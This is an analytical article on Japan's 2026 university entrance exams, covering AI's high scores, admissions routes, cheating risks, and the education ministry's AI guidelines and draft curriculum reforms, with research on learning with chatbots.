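By the summer of 2026, public debate over the Common Test focused more on how hard the exam had become for people than on AI. Some critics wanted to bring back the National Center Test, which the Common Test had replaced in 2021. More universities were turning to comprehensive selection, which relies on documents, interviews and essays. AI's effect on each option depends mostly on whether anyone supervises applicants while they work.

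### How much harder the 2026 exam was

The education company Carpe Diem, which analysed the January papers with University of Tokyo students, thinks the year may have been a turning point. Its view appears in Toyo Keizai's *令和は｢高3から1年で逆転合格｣通用しない！超難化した2026年入試が受験史に残る｢転換点｣だったかもしれないワケ* (2026). The article cites estimates from the Toshin cram schools that, among candidates who took a full set of subjects, science applicants averaged 600 marks out of 1,000, down from 636 the year before, and humanities applicants 593, down from 621.

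The fall looks smaller over a longer period. The table compares the 2026 averages with those for 2022 to 2025, which come from the education ministry's 2025 review of the National Center.

| Subject | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese (out of 200) | 110.3 | 105.7 | 116.5 | 126.7 | 116.4 |
| First mathematics paper | 38.0 | 55.7 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 47.2 |
| Second mathematics paper | 43.1 | 61.5 | 57.7 | 51.6 | 54.5 |
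| English (out of 200) | 121.3 | 116.2 | 118.8 | 119.0 | 117.5 |
| Physics | 60.7 | 63.4 | 63.0 | 59.0 | 45.6 |
| Chemistry | 47.6 | 54.0 | 54.8 | 45.3 | 56.9 |
| Total (out of 800) | 421 | 456 | 462 | 455 | 438 |

On these papers, the 2026 exam was harder than the three before it but easier than the one in 2022. Physics scores fell by 13 marks in a year, but chemistry scores rose by almost 12, and Japanese scores only returned to their 2024 level. Informatics, which is too new for the table, accounts for another 12.7 marks of the drop that Toshin reported. The totals are only a rough guide to difficulty, because different people sit the exam each year, the 2025 papers followed a new curriculum, and the National Center adjusted some of the 2023 science marks.

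An average can also hide differences in how hard students found a paper. The head of a cram school for Japanese scored 191 out of 200 on that year's Japanese paper and described it in Toyo Keizai's *【共通テスト2026】国語､難化の正体は…東大卒も191点* (2026). The tutor thought that 180 marks, which was ChatGPT's score, had become harder to reach, mainly because of a section on analysing a picture book about sardines, while 160 had become easier.

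A harder exam can change where candidates apply, though it does not by itself change their ranking. In *〈異常事態〉国公立離れで私大受験者が急増､定員厳格化もあり｢模試A判定でも不合格｣の26年度大学入試*, Tajima (2026) described a move away from national and public universities and a surge of applicants to private ones, which rejected even some candidates with the top rating in mock exams, partly because of tighter enrolment limits. Since nearly everyone's marks fell, a science applicant who scored 36 marks less than expected was at little disadvantage, except at universities that screen by a fixed mark. But candidates choose where to apply before they see their official scores, and a low total is discouraging even when other candidates' totals are low too.

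### Nishioka's defence of the Common Test

Issei Nishioka, who helped edit a manga series about pupils aiming for the University of Tokyo, answered the critics in Toyo Keizai over the summer. On 29 July, Nishioka attributed the move from the National Center Test to the Common Test to advances in AI and the demands of society. A second article, on 22 August, described 2026 as the year when thinking came to matter more than how much a candidate knows, and reported that many candidates had to change their plans abruptly after seeing their marks. In *｢共通テストはバカに厳しい｣センター試験との明確な差…2カ月間猛勉強しても点数が伸びない必然とは* (3 September), Nishioka (2026) argued that two months of hard cramming no longer raises a score.

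AI can explain only part of the change. The Central Council for Education proposed replacing the National Center Test in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. Naoki Kuramoto of Tohoku University acknowledged that the test had problems but found the decision to abolish it abrupt. After studying how Japanese critics talk about entrance exams, Kuramoto predicted in 2017 that the replacement would face fierce criticism whatever it contained.

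Andreas Schleicher, head of education at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, told reporters in Tokyo in May 2023 that AI would eventually solve most university entrance exams and that exams should therefore test thinking, according to 客観日本's *教育、入学試験の根本的見直しを OECD局長 AI対応で提言* (2023). ChatGPT has since scored 97 percent on the Common Test, which was already trying to test thinking. AI therefore gives Japan no reason to prefer reasoning questions to recall questions, since it does well on both. A better argument for Nishioka's side is that pupils who practise reasoning for three years learn more than pupils who practise recall, which could be true whether or not machines can reason.

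There is also a substantive case for the older exam. Sayo Kimura of Fukui Prefectural University says its question-setters had built up expertise in machine-marked questions since 1979 and were independent of the government. The ministry shows no sign of going back. The head of its admissions office told the higher-education magazine Between that the Common Test clearly differs from its predecessor. The ministry's outline for the January 2027 exam again requires questions to assess thinking, judgment and expression. The outline dates from June 2025, seven months before the AI scores, so it was not a response to them.

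### Long texts and reading speed

Some candidates complain that the mathematics papers now read like a Japanese-language exam. Toyo Keizai's *｢共通一次｣なら10分で満点？* contrasts today's long questions with those of the 1979 exam, which were often little more than formulas and figures. Nishioka's point about cramming could support the complaint. If two months of study no longer help much, marks may depend more on reading habits pupils have developed since childhood, which vary from home to home.

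Li Fengliang, a professor of education at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made this argument most fully in September, about Chinese exams. Li thinks that reading speed has little to do with original thought, which often requires rereading a difficult text slowly. Children from poorer homes have usually read less, so a gifted one may lose marks by not finishing the paper. Li wants mathematics and science papers to use short questions and language papers to test reading. The argument is plausible, but Li offers no data on how much speed affects the results.

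Kato, of Tohoku University, measured how much text and how many graphs and tables candidates had to read in the Common Test's physics papers. The load rose sharply over the first three tests, from 2021 to 2023, and came back down in 2024. The average score slipped from 63.4 to 63.0 that year, though it should have risen if reading had been the main obstacle. This evidence is not conclusive, because the physics itself may have become harder at the same time. Kato also found that results on questions about scientific inquiry could depend heavily on whether textbooks had covered the example. That seems closer to what went wrong in 2026, when Obunsha found the physics paper full of questions that textbooks seldom contain.

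The National Center could test the complaint by giving volunteers a past exam and allowing half of them, chosen at random, 50 percent more time. If the extra time helped some candidates far more than others of similar knowledge, speed would be affecting the ranking. Longer texts penalise slow human readers without making the exam noticeably harder for language models.

### Comprehensive selection and AI-written applications

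In 2000, only about 1 percent of university entrants were admitted through the forerunner of comprehensive selection. By 2024, according to education ministry figures, about 16 percent entered through comprehensive selection and about 35 percent through recommendation by a high school. National universities still admit roughly four-fifths of their students through the general exams. Tohoku University, one of the largest, plans to move all its admissions to comprehensive selection by 2050. The ministry's *令和9年度大学入学者選抜実施要項（令和８年５月27日付け）等に関するＱ＆Ａ* (2026) confirms that a faculty may fill at most half its places by school recommendation but sets no limit for comprehensive selection.

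Part of the recent growth came from recommendation routes that relied mainly on written tests. In late 2024, Toyo University, a private university in Tokyo, received about 20,000 applications for a recommendation route based mainly on a written test in December. The ministry's guidelines at the time did not allow subject tests before 1 February. In June 2025, the ministry relaxed the rule for universities that combined an early test with essays, interviews or documents, as Obunsha reported. Some universities then gave the test nearly all the weight or scored nothing else. On 27 May 2026, a council of university and high-school representatives called this practice highly regrettable.

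The ministry responded by making interviews compulsory in both comprehensive selection and recommendation. Its notice of the same day gives existing routes that cannot comply at once until the 2029 admissions round, and exempts some recommendations from partner schools whose applicants promise to enrol. Comprehensive selection must also now use documents that applicants write themselves, such as a statement of purpose or a study plan, according to Obunsha's *今年から年内入試は面接必須！ 既存の入試は2029年度まで猶予！* (2026). Previously, the guidelines only encouraged the use of such documents.

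The notice cites the purpose of these routes as the reason for the interviews and does not mention AI. However, interviewers can ask applicants to explain their statements of purpose, which a chatbot can write in seconds.

The ministry leaves the rules on AI use to each university. A ministry slide from August 2025 gives three examples without naming the universities:

| University | What it tells applicants about AI |
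|---|---|
| A | Write the documents from your own thinking. Whether you used AI will not affect how we assess them. |
| B | We do not count AI-generated work as yours, and you may not use AI unless we say so. |
| C | Submit something you have thought through fully, on your own responsibility, to avoid suspicion of cheating or a poor match with the course. |

A pupil who applies to both A and B with the same AI-assisted statement breaks the rules at only one of them. University B's rule is the clearest but also the hardest to enforce. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 200 let a chatbot write the statement. A detector that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would accuse 180 guilty applicants and 40 innocent ones. Real detectors can do much worse. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) found that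 several detectors wrongly flagged most of the English essays by non-native writers in its sample.

University A's approach avoids false accusations, but it makes the statement weaker evidence of the applicant's writing ability. The statement can still be useful as a list of interview topics. Admission then depends much more on the quality of the interview.

### Interviews, oral exams and supervised writing

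According to the ministry's Q&A, the compulsory interview can be a debate, a presentation or an oral exam, and it can be held online. Applicants must respond on the spot to substantial questions, and more than one assessor must judge them directly, so universities can't replace the interview with an AI interview or written answers. Applicants can still rehearse with a chatbot, which costs far less than a private coach. In an online interview, they could also read a chatbot's answers off a second screen. The ministry's new guidelines include precautions for online exams.

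Interviews take a lot of staff time. If two academics spend half an hour each on an applicant, including the documents and the marking, that is one hour of staff time per applicant. For 20,000 applicants, 200 academics would each need 100 hours, probably within a few weeks in autumn. The Common Test also costs money. The National Center spent 12.4 billion yen in the 2024 financial year, or about 25,000 yen per applicant, not counting much of the work that universities do. But it supplied scores to universities 1.64 million times for the 2025 exam, at about 7,600 yen each time. A candidate who applies to four universities can use the same score at all of them but would need four interviews.

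A single interview is also a shaky measure. Eva, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2004), in *An admissions OSCE*, had 117 applicants to a Canadian medical school go through ten short interviews, each with a different task and assessor. The combined score had a reliability of 0.65, where 1 would mean perfectly stable results. A standard formula relates this to the reliability *r* of one interview:

reliability of ten interviews = 10*r* ÷ (1 + 9*r*)

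Setting the left side to 0.65 gives an *r* of about 0.16. A longer Japanese interview with two assessors should be more reliable than that, but the topic or the assessors may still affect how well an applicant does. Several short, independent interviews would be more reliable than one long one, but harder to schedule.

Supervised writing is easier to organise. Kyushu University's School of Interdisciplinary Science and Innovation fills 15 places through a route that does not require the Common Test. Under its guidelines for 2027 admissions, applicants attend two lectures on campus, one mainly from the humanities and one mainly from science, and write essays about them there. Applicants cannot use AI while writing the essays or prepare answers to a lecture they have not heard. The school also considers a statement of purpose and a record of activities, which applicants write beforehand.

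Essays still need markers, and universities already struggle with marking. Setting and marking questions takes up research time and mistakes still happen, so the ministry has commissioned Saga University to study, with Tohoku and Kansai universities, how generative AI might help staff with admissions work. The ministry budgeted 10 million yen for 2025 and wants guidelines that all universities can use. Generative AI makes essays written at home less trustworthy, but it may make essays written under supervision easier to mark, provided that people check the marks.

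All these methods can favour richer applicants. Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021), in *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income and SAT scores*, analysed essays from about 60,000 applicants to the University of California and found that family income was more closely related to essay content than to scores on the SAT, the American admissions test. Japanese applicants may differ, but wealthy families in Japan can also pay for coaching, and for overseas trips and other activities to write about. A free chatbot may narrow the gap in drafting, but not in the experiences applicants can write about. The ministry lets universities reserve places for applicants disadvantaged by their home circumstances or region, as long as the universities use a separate admissions category and can explain their reasons.

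### How students do after admission

The fairest way to compare these routes would be to see which best predicts how students do at university. Tohoku University has defended expanding comprehensive selection by citing the good grades of students who entered that way. But those students also had to show academic ability, often through written tests, and most had made Tohoku their first choice. Their grades are therefore weak evidence for admitting people on essays and interviews alone.

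However, Urasaka, Nishimura and colleagues (2013) found in *大学入試制度の多様化に関する比較分析* that working graduates who had taken an academic exam to enter university did better in the labour market on average than those who had not. The exam itself may not be the reason, because those who took it may already have been stronger pupils or have gone to more selective universities. These graduates also applied long before anyone could use ChatGPT to write a statement.

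Studies of this kind share a serious problem: nobody knows what grades the rejected applicants would have earned. Those who got in tend to have similar exam marks, which hides much of the relationship between marks and later grades. Statisticians measure such a relationship with a correlation, which is 0 if there is none and 1 if it is perfect. If a university selects only by exam mark, they can estimate the correlation for all applicants:

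estimated correlation = *r* × *k* ÷ √(1 + *r*² × (*k*² − 1))

Here *r* is the correlation among admitted students, and *k* is the spread of marks among all applicants divided by the spread among those admitted. If *r* is 0.2 and *k* is 2, the estimate is 0.4 ÷ √1.12, or about 0.38. An exam that looks nearly useless among a university's own students may therefore have been a reasonable guide for choosing them.

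The correction is less reliable when a university uses several measures. An applicant to Kyoto University with a low January mark must do very well on the second-stage exam to get in. Kyoto students with low January marks will therefore tend to have high second-stage marks, so the January exam may seem to predict nothing. A university could learn more by admitting a few randomly chosen applicants from just below its borderline and following their progress, though others who narrowly missed out would probably object.

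A student's grades may now partly reflect a chatbot's work. A study of how well January marks predict university performance should therefore compare them with supervised university exams as well as coursework. Otherwise, the marks could seem to lose their predictive value only because chatbots had made everyone's coursework look alike.

### Computer-based testing

The National Center has looked into moving the Common Test to computers. It considered a computer-based exam for informatics and reported on the possibilities in 2021, but introduced the subject on paper in 2025. A ministry panel on admissions, which also finished its work in 2021, treated computer-based testing as a longer-term question, and neither body set a date for the change. Saga University has used tablets in some of its admissions tests since the late 2010s.

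Computers would allow questions with video, simulations or typed answers. The main difficulty is holding an exam for nearly half a million people at once, since few places have enough identical machines. Spreading the exam over several weeks would solve this, but it would require many versions so that later candidates couldn't learn the questions from earlier ones, and the versions would have to be equally difficult. The National Center already needs up to 707 academics and about two years to write each year's questions. It would have to build a large stock of tested questions and keep them secret, whereas it now publishes every paper within days.

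AI makes that secrecy more valuable and harder to maintain. A candidate who photographs or remembers a few questions can use a chatbot that same evening to produce worked solutions for later candidates. Language models could write many new questions cheaply, but their estimates of how hard questions are for people tend to be inaccurate, so the National Center would still have to test them on pupils. Exam computers would also need to be locked down so that candidates could not open a chatbot.

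### Exams that allow AI

The opposite approach is to let every candidate use AI and assess what they add to it. University B has left this option open by promising to announce any assessment for which applicants may use AI. Simply allowing ChatGPT on the January papers would hardly work, because most candidates would score close to 97 percent and the few remaining marks would not separate them.

A better exam would start from a flawed AI answer. A history examiner could give candidates ChatGPT's weak world history essay and ask them to find its faults and write a better one. This would reward the knowledge that Satoshi Endo of LifePrompt thinks people need to question AI. But another chatbot could also criticise the essay, perhaps better than most candidates. The examiner would have to try every task on current models first and keep only those where a knowledgeable person still made a difference,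 and there may be fewer of these every year.

Fairness would also require the university to supply the same model to everyone, because free and paid products can differ widely, as they did in the Korea Times trial. The ministry also asks universities to give about two years' notice before they add or remove an exam subject, so if a university announced an AI-assisted subject in December 2026, the first candidates would normally take it in early 2029, with models that nobody can test today.

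### Cheating in the exam hall

Every argument for supervised exams depends on candidates working without help. In January 2022, a candidate taking the Common Test filmed part of the world history paper with a hidden smartphone and sent the images to people who thought they were answering a tutoring request. One of them, a University of Tokyo student, alerted the National Center. In February 2024, an 18-year-old sitting a Waseda University exam photographed chemistry questions with smart glasses and asked for answers on the social network X. The university learned of it from someone who had replied. It cancelled the applicant's results, and the police referred the case to prosecutors.

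People, not AI, supplied the answers in the Waseda case, though it often comes up in discussions of AI. In both cases, the candidate had to find strangers who knew the subject, and one of those strangers exposed the scheme. A candidate using a chatbot would need no helper, which removes the most likely witness. Chatbots also answer fast enough that time would not be much of an obstacle.

AI companies could take over part of the witness's role. During China's national entrance exam in June 2025, several Chinese companies stopped their chatbots from answering questions from photographs. Companies could do the same during Japan's two-day exam in January. This would inconvenience other users, and candidates could still use a model running on their phones.

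The next Common Test takes place on 16 and 17 January 2027. After the 2022 case, the National Center began giving every candidate a leaflet on cheating and its consequences. Candidates must switch off phones, watches and other devices and put them in their bags before the exam, and anyone caught cheating loses the marks for every subject. The ministry's guidelines for 2027 admissions require universities to check applicants' identities properly and now cover impersonation and false statements in application documents. Universities may add their own rules if they announce them beforehand, such as a ban on electronic devices while applicants wait for an interview.

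Smart glasses are a problem because many candidates need ordinary glasses to read the paper. Invigilators cannot tell everyone to put their glasses away, so they have to recognise the ones with cameras, which look more like ordinary glasses with every new model. Closer inspection would require time and staff, but far less of both than interviewing all 464,000 people who sat the exam in 2026.

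## February to December 2026: the education ministry and teaching in schools

No public comment on the AI scores by the education minister, the ministry or the National Center is known. At least two people served as minister in 2026, Yohei Matsumoto in June and Yoshihiro Seki by the end of September. 先端教育オンライン's *【9月29日関芳弘文部科学大臣会見要旨】AI研究の新事業で31件採択* (2026) summarises a 29 September press conference at which Seki discussed a new AI research programme. Either minister may have mentioned the scores in passing at a press conference like this one.

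On 19 January, the day after the exam and the day before Nikkei published the scores, the ministry wrote to universities about cheating. A candidate had used an electronic device during the Common Test, and the ministry asked universities to patrol exam rooms properly and tell invigilators to watch candidates' hands and eyes. Later in the year, Hiroki Tajima, head of the ministry's entrance-exam office, spoke to Between about the progress of exam reform. He called testing informatics an important step in a digital age. Neither he nor the interviewer mentioned ChatGPT's full marks in the subject.

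In August 2025, the ministry's review of the National Center already listed AI among the rapid changes facing Japan, along with a falling birth rate and international tension. Most of what the ministry did about AI in schools in 2026 continued earlier work.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Provisional guidelines on generative AI in schools |
| School year from April 2024 | 66 pilot schools |
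| December 2024 | Second version of the AI guidelines; work begins on new curriculum guidelines |
| School year from April 2025 | 281 pilot schools |
| 20 January 2026 | Nikkei publishes the AI scores |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI Japan presents to a curriculum working group |
| April 2026 | 562 pilot designations |
| 30 June 2026 | Review of AI policy, with a plan to revise the AI guidelines |
| 31 August 2026 | Draft summary of the new curriculum guidelines |
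| 5 October 2026 | Finished summary, followed by a month of public comment |

### The AI guidelines and the pilot schools

The ministry's AI guidelines for schools are advisory and neither ban nor require generative AI. Under the guidelines, teachers should first consider whether using AI in a lesson would help pupils develop the abilities the curriculum aims at, and a person should always make the final judgment. The guidelines describe lessons about AI, lessons on how to use it, and lessons in ordinary subjects where pupils use it as a tool.

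The 562 pilot-school designations for 2026 cover 478 schools, because some schools have more than one, according to the ministry's June review. Japan has more than 30,000 elementary, junior-high and high schools, so fewer than 2% take part. Only 107 of the designations are for using AI in teaching. Another 277 are for using it in school administration, and 178 are for testing materials that teach pupils about AI and information.

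In one pilot, children at an elementary school in Osaka compared a news article written by AI with a real one. Junior-high pupils in Miyagi wrote in English about a person they admired, then asked a chatbot for corrections and used its voice input to check their pronunciation. In a Japanese class in Tsukuba, groups discussed a question, asked AI for points they had missed, and reconsidered before reaching a conclusion. High-school pupils in Ibaraki used AI to write Python code for an app, and one was glad to be able to study code they could not have written alone.

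These accounts describe what pupils did and how they felt about it, but do not compare the pupils' progress with that of a class without AI. The ministry could make that comparison in the same schools by randomly choosing which classes start using AI in April and which in September, then testing all of them without AI before the September group starts.

AI has spread faster among staff. In the school year that began in April 2023, 76.7 percent of schools reported that nobody on the staff used generative AI for administrative work. Two years later, that figure had fallen to 16.3 percent, though only 17 percent of schools had at least half their staff using AI for this work.

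### OpenAI's presentation and the June review

On 13 February, less than four weeks after the scores came out, Shoko Utsunomiya of OpenAI Japan spoke to the working group planning lessons on information and technology. Her slides, *初中等教育におけるAI活用と社会におけるAIの進化* (2026), mention GPT-5.2, the model that had just scored 97 percent, but not its exam results. Utsunomiya argued that AI should be part of many subjects, rather than one part of a single subject. Pupils would learn to use AI, handle it responsibly and understand its characteristics in informatics, the core subject for this, and then use it in Japanese, mathematics, science and social studies.

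OpenAI would gain from this proposal, since pupils who use AI in every subject are likely to become customers. But there is also a good educational reason for it: a pupil who has studied the Meiji period can more easily spot a mistake in a chatbot's account of it than one who has only learned in informatics that chatbots make mistakes.

A week later, another working group met to discuss foreign languages. Its agenda included redefining why pupils should learn a foreign language in the age of AI. The ministry had drawn up the agenda from earlier discussions, so this item was probably not a response to ChatGPT's score of 96.5 percent in English. But it was the closest the ministry came to asking, as the exam's critics did, whether a skill is worth learning when a machine has it.

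On 18 June, the Japan Innovation Party addressed *“AI for Education” 初等中等教育段階での生成AI利活用に関する提言* (2026) to Matsumoto, pressing the ministry to move faster. The party likened the AI guidelines to telling teachers to drive safely on an unpaved road without guardrails. It wanted the ministry to state where AI helps and where pupils should not use it.

In its review of 30 June, the ministry proposed almost exactly that. It plans to issue version 2.1 of the AI guidelines without waiting for the new curriculum, and to include concrete examples of good uses and uses to avoid. The revision would also cover how to set and mark work when pupils have AI, and what to do when they skip the thinking an exercise is meant to require. The ministry may have reached these ideas independently, since its review relies heavily on an OECD report on AI in education, published on 19 January, that contains similar warnings.

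### The draft curriculum guidelines

The curriculum guidelines matter more than the AI guidelines because they set what every school teaches. On 31 August, the ministry showed its draft summary to a panel of the Central Council for Education. Elementary schools would teach about information within the existing period for integrated studies, in which pupils do projects across subjects. Junior high schools would have a new subject, provisionally called Information and Technology. High schools already teach informatics. Pupils would study programming, information literacy and the use of AI progressively from one level to the next, according to Jiji Press.

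Students would also learn how AI works and how it affects people's thinking. News On Japan's *Japan Overhauls School Curriculum for AI Age* (2026) reports that the reason given in the draft is that false information on social media, biased values and AI's growing influence on people's decisions could deepen divisions in democratic societies.

The total number of lessons in a year would stay the same. To free up time, the ministry intends to trim textbooks and let elementary and junior high schools cut the lessons in a subject by up to about 15 percent. A subject with 140 lessons a year could lose 21. Schools could use that time for pupils who need particular support, or for teachers' research and training. But if the ministry does not trim the content enough, teachers will have to cover nearly the same material in fewer lessons, leaving less time for discussion.

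The draft would also change how teachers grade pupils' attitude to learning, because critics say nobody can judge it objectively. It would allow special timetables for pupils who do not attend school and for those with exceptional talents.

| Level | Ministry issues the final guidelines | Full introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | By March 2027 | April 2028 |
| Elementary school | By March 2027 | April 2030 |
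| Junior high school | By March 2027 | April 2031 |
| High school | By March 2028 | April 2032, starting with new entrants |

Schools could adjust their lesson hours from April 2028, and the new lessons on information would begin in stages from the same year. But if the Common Test follows the curriculum, as it did when informatics was added in 2025, the first candidates to have spent all of high school under the new guidelines will sit it in January 2035, nine years after the AI scores of January 2026. Lessons on how to check a source should stay useful for longer than lessons on how to use a particular product, which would soon be out of date.

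The council's curriculum subcommittee completed the latest version, a summary, on 5 October. The ministry invited comments on it from 6 October to 5 November and received 17,757, of which 10,036 came from school staff, according to 日本時事新聞's *次期学習指導要領の審議まとめに意見1万7757件 56.5％が教職員 授業時数の削減に賛否* (2026). Respondents were divided over cutting lesson hours. People who send in comments tend to have strong views, so the responses are a better guide to the arguments than to how many teachers hold each view. The council plans to make its formal recommendation this winter.

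### Objections to the draft

Akahata, the Japanese Communist Party's daily newspaper, objected on 1 September that the draft would tighten state control of education. It argued that clearer guidelines and their new digital edition would put more pressure on schools to teach exactly as the state prescribes. The ministry presents the digital edition as a convenience for teachers planning lessons, and the flexible hours do give schools more freedom. The draft could leave schools with more control over how many lessons they give but less over what happens in them.

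In an editorial on 5 September, the conservative daily Sekai Nippo supported more teaching about information and AI but pointed out that Japan still has too few specialist teachers. It also warned that pupils who turn to AI for everything will struggle to develop their own thinking and judgment. Its most serious doubt was about entrance exams. It argued that Japanese schools change how they teach only when the exams for the next level of education change.

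If that is right, high schools will take the new material on information seriously, because most Common Test candidates are tested on it. They will have less reason to spend time on pupils' own investigations, which a machine-marked exam can hardly assess. Comprehensive selection gives schools some reason to make time for them, since interviewers can ask about an applicant's projects, but most students at national universities still enter through the general exams.

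The ministry is more cautious about screens than about AI lessons. On 22 October, it proposed that textbooks from 2030 should normally combine paper and digital material (マイナビニュース, *デジタル教科書は紙との併用を基本とする文科省素案。小学4年以下は完全デジタル化を認めない方針*, 2026). The proposal would bar fully digital textbooks before the fifth year of elementary school, partly out of concern for how children learn to read, and would then allow them only in some subjects, such as foreign languages, music and informatics. Noriko Arai, who found that many pupils could not reliably understand sentences from their textbooks, had long argued for putting reading first.

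### Less recall and more inquiry

Many people who want to change the exam also want schools to spend less time on memorising and more on inquiry, in which pupils choose a question and investigate it. The Japan Innovation Party envisaged AI helping with learning that has definite answers while teachers concentrate on open-ended learning, for example by helping pupils find and tackle a problem in their own surroundings.

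The division sounds natural after ChatGPT scored 97 percent on questions with known answers. The party expects AI tutors to teach facts, each at the right moment for the individual pupil, while the teacher monitors the class like an operator in a control room for self-driving cars. It does not propose that pupils learn fewer facts. The plan's success would depend on how well pupils learn from AI. The national achievement test offers some evidence on a separate question, whether pupils need more practice in inquiry.

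Pupils in the last year of elementary school and the last year of junior high took the national academic test between April and May 2026. In the Japanese-language section, they did worse on written-answer questions than on other kinds, and the junior-high average on them was below 50 percent, according to News On Japan's *National Academic Test Shows Persistent Writing Challenges in Japanese* (2026). The ministry analyzed three written questions and identified what went wrong.

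| Question | Correct | Most notable mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, elementary: quote a book on the colours of clothes and explain how to dress for hot weather | 33.6% | Gave an idea without quoting the book properly (29.1%) |
| Japanese, junior high: explain what the word *kippari* ("firmly") conveys in a sentence and what such words achieve | 39.3% | Explained the sentence but not the wider effect, using the text (35.1%) |
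| English, junior high: give an opinion about using the internet, with a reason | 28.4% | Gave an opinion without an adequate reason (43.6%) |

On all three, many pupils had something to say but could not support it. Memorising more would not have helped much, because the elementary question supplied the book and the junior-high one supplied the text. More practice in building an argument probably would have helped, which so far favours the reformers.

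The mathematics results are less helpful to them. One elementary question asked for the two pictures in which a red tape was 1.5 times as long as a white one. Only 34.5 percent of pupils chose correctly. Slightly more, 35.7 percent, chose the pictures in which the red tape was longer by one and a half marks on the scale, because they had misunderstood what "1.5 times" means. A pupil with this misunderstanding who investigates, say, how much rubbish the school produces will get the percentages wrong and may never notice.

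The ministry also asked pupils how they learn. Junior-high pupils who said they had definitely tackled problems on their own initiative in class scored an average of 67.9 percent in mathematics, compared with 34.1 percent for those who said they had not done so at all. This is only limited support for active lessons. The correlation in mathematics was about 0.3, so pupils' answers to this question account for roughly a tenth of the variation in their scores, and pupils who already understand mathematics find it much easier to take the initiative.

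Experiments are better evidence. *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) pooled 164 studies. Learners left to discover things without help did 0.38 standard deviations worse than those taught explicitly, a gap of almost four points on the deviation-score scale. When teachers guided the discovery, for instance with feedback or worked examples, learners did 0.30 standard deviations better than those taught in other ways.

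Inquiry can work well if a teacher who knows the subject guides it. This takes more skill and usually more time than a lecture. The draft's plan to trim content could free up the time, but cutting ideas such as ratio would be a mistake because so much else depends on them.

### How many pupils study with AI

Pupils are already using generative AI to study, before the new curriculum takes effect. The 2025 survey by Benesse and the University of Tokyo, which covers about 20,000 pairs of parents and children, asked about this use outside school. The table is from VIEW next.

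| Pupils who used AI for study outside school | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school, years 4 to 6 | – | – | 11.3% |
| Junior high school | 8.9% | 19.6% | 32.7% |
| High school | 15.2% | 33.5% | 57.7% |

These figures include pupils who used it once a month or less. Use rises with age, from 8 percent in the fourth year of elementary school to 41 percent in the last year of junior high, when many pupils are preparing for high-school entrance exams.

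In June 2026, Meiko Network Japan, which runs a chain of cram schools, surveyed 1,000 parents of children from the fifth year of elementary school to the end of high school. Nikkei reports that 48.6 percent said their child used AI for study or homework at least a few times a month. The comparable figure for summer 2025 in the Benesse survey is about 37 percent if each year group counts equally, even though it also includes less frequent users. AI use has probably grown, but parents may not know what their children do, and the two companies surveyed different families.

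Meiko also asked whether children still need human teaching now that AI and free learning materials are so common, and 82.2 percent of the parents said yes. Meiko sells lessons from human tutors, so it has a commercial interest in this answer, but the answer fits with how parents behave, since many of those who said yes presumably also let their children use AI.

### Trials of learning with AI

Both the Japan Innovation Party and the ministry rely on the Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which practising mathematics with an ordinary chatbot lowered students' marks on a later test without AI. During practice, however, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those with only notes and a textbook, and those with a tutoring version that gave hints scored 127 percent higher.

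These changes are relative. Suppose, for example, that the students without AI averaged 30 marks out of 100 both in practice and on the test.

| Students practised with | Marks in practice | Marks on the later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 30 | 30 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 44 | 25 |
| Tutoring chatbot | 68 | 30 |

Students who used the tutoring chatbot more than doubled their practice marks but did no better on the mathematics test than students who had worked from a book. The tutoring chatbot's hints did prevent the harm that the ordinary chatbot caused. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would overestimate how much the tutoring chatbot helped students learn.

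The trial used models from before 2025, and newer ones are better at mathematics. This probably makes little difference to the main problem, students copying answers, because an ordinary chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is even more tempting to copy from. A newer tutoring chatbot might do better if it is also better at identifying what a student has misunderstood.

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a Harvard University trial that gives more reason for optimism. Each of the 194 students learned one physics topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around discussion and problem-solving. On tests straight after the lessons, the typical gain was more than twice as large with the AI tutor as in the class. The researchers had written the tutor's instructions carefully and given it step-by-step solutions so that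 it would guide students accurately. But a test on the same day does not show what students will remember by the January entrance exam, and Harvard undergraduates are unusually good at studying alone.

AI can also help teachers instead of pupils. Tutor CoPilot, from Stanford University, is for people who tutor children online. When a tutor notices a mistake and presses a button, it suggests a teaching strategy and a reply that the tutor can edit. Pupils never talk to the AI, so they cannot copy answers from it. According to the ministry's review, the tool raised the pass rate on short tests by 9 percent among pupils of inexperienced tutors, and those tutors more often asked pupils to explain their thinking.

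Feedback on written work is another promising use of AI, given the results of the national test. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025) pooled 41 studies comparing AI and human feedback. Students learned about as much from either, though they trusted the human feedback more. A teacher with 40 essays to mark could therefore let AI comment on the first drafts.

The effect of feedback depends a lot on how pupils use it. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2025) watched students revise essays with help from a human expert or ChatGPT. Students working with the expert usually identified the problem, asked for help, judged the advice and asked again before changing anything. Some students using ChatGPT simply pasted in its suggestions.

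Pupils may not realise that they are learning less. In experiments by Fernandes and colleagues (2026), people solved more logic problems with AI but overestimated how well they had done. Pupils who feel well prepared after using a chatbot have little reason to go back to the textbook.

In December 2025, before the AI scores came out, an official of Japan's Digital Agency told a workshop that computer-assisted learning has large effects, citing randomised trials in developed countries. The official's slides define it as learning with software that delivers educational content, which includes drill programs that mark an answer and choose the next exercise but do not do the exercise for the pupil. Good results from those programs are poor evidence for giving pupils a general chatbot, which can do the exercise for them.

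### Teachers' views of AI in class

For its April 2026 issue, *Career Guidance* brought together four high-school teachers from Kanagawa and Tokyo to discuss how far pupils' use of AI is acceptable. All four use AI themselves. A mathematics teacher at a private school in Tokyo uses it in lessons and for paperwork, and trains colleagues. A home economics teacher at a public school in Kanagawa uses it to correct the short essays that pupils write for university applications. The magazine asked them to distinguish between handing the whole task to AI, using it to help one's own thinking and using it to create something better.

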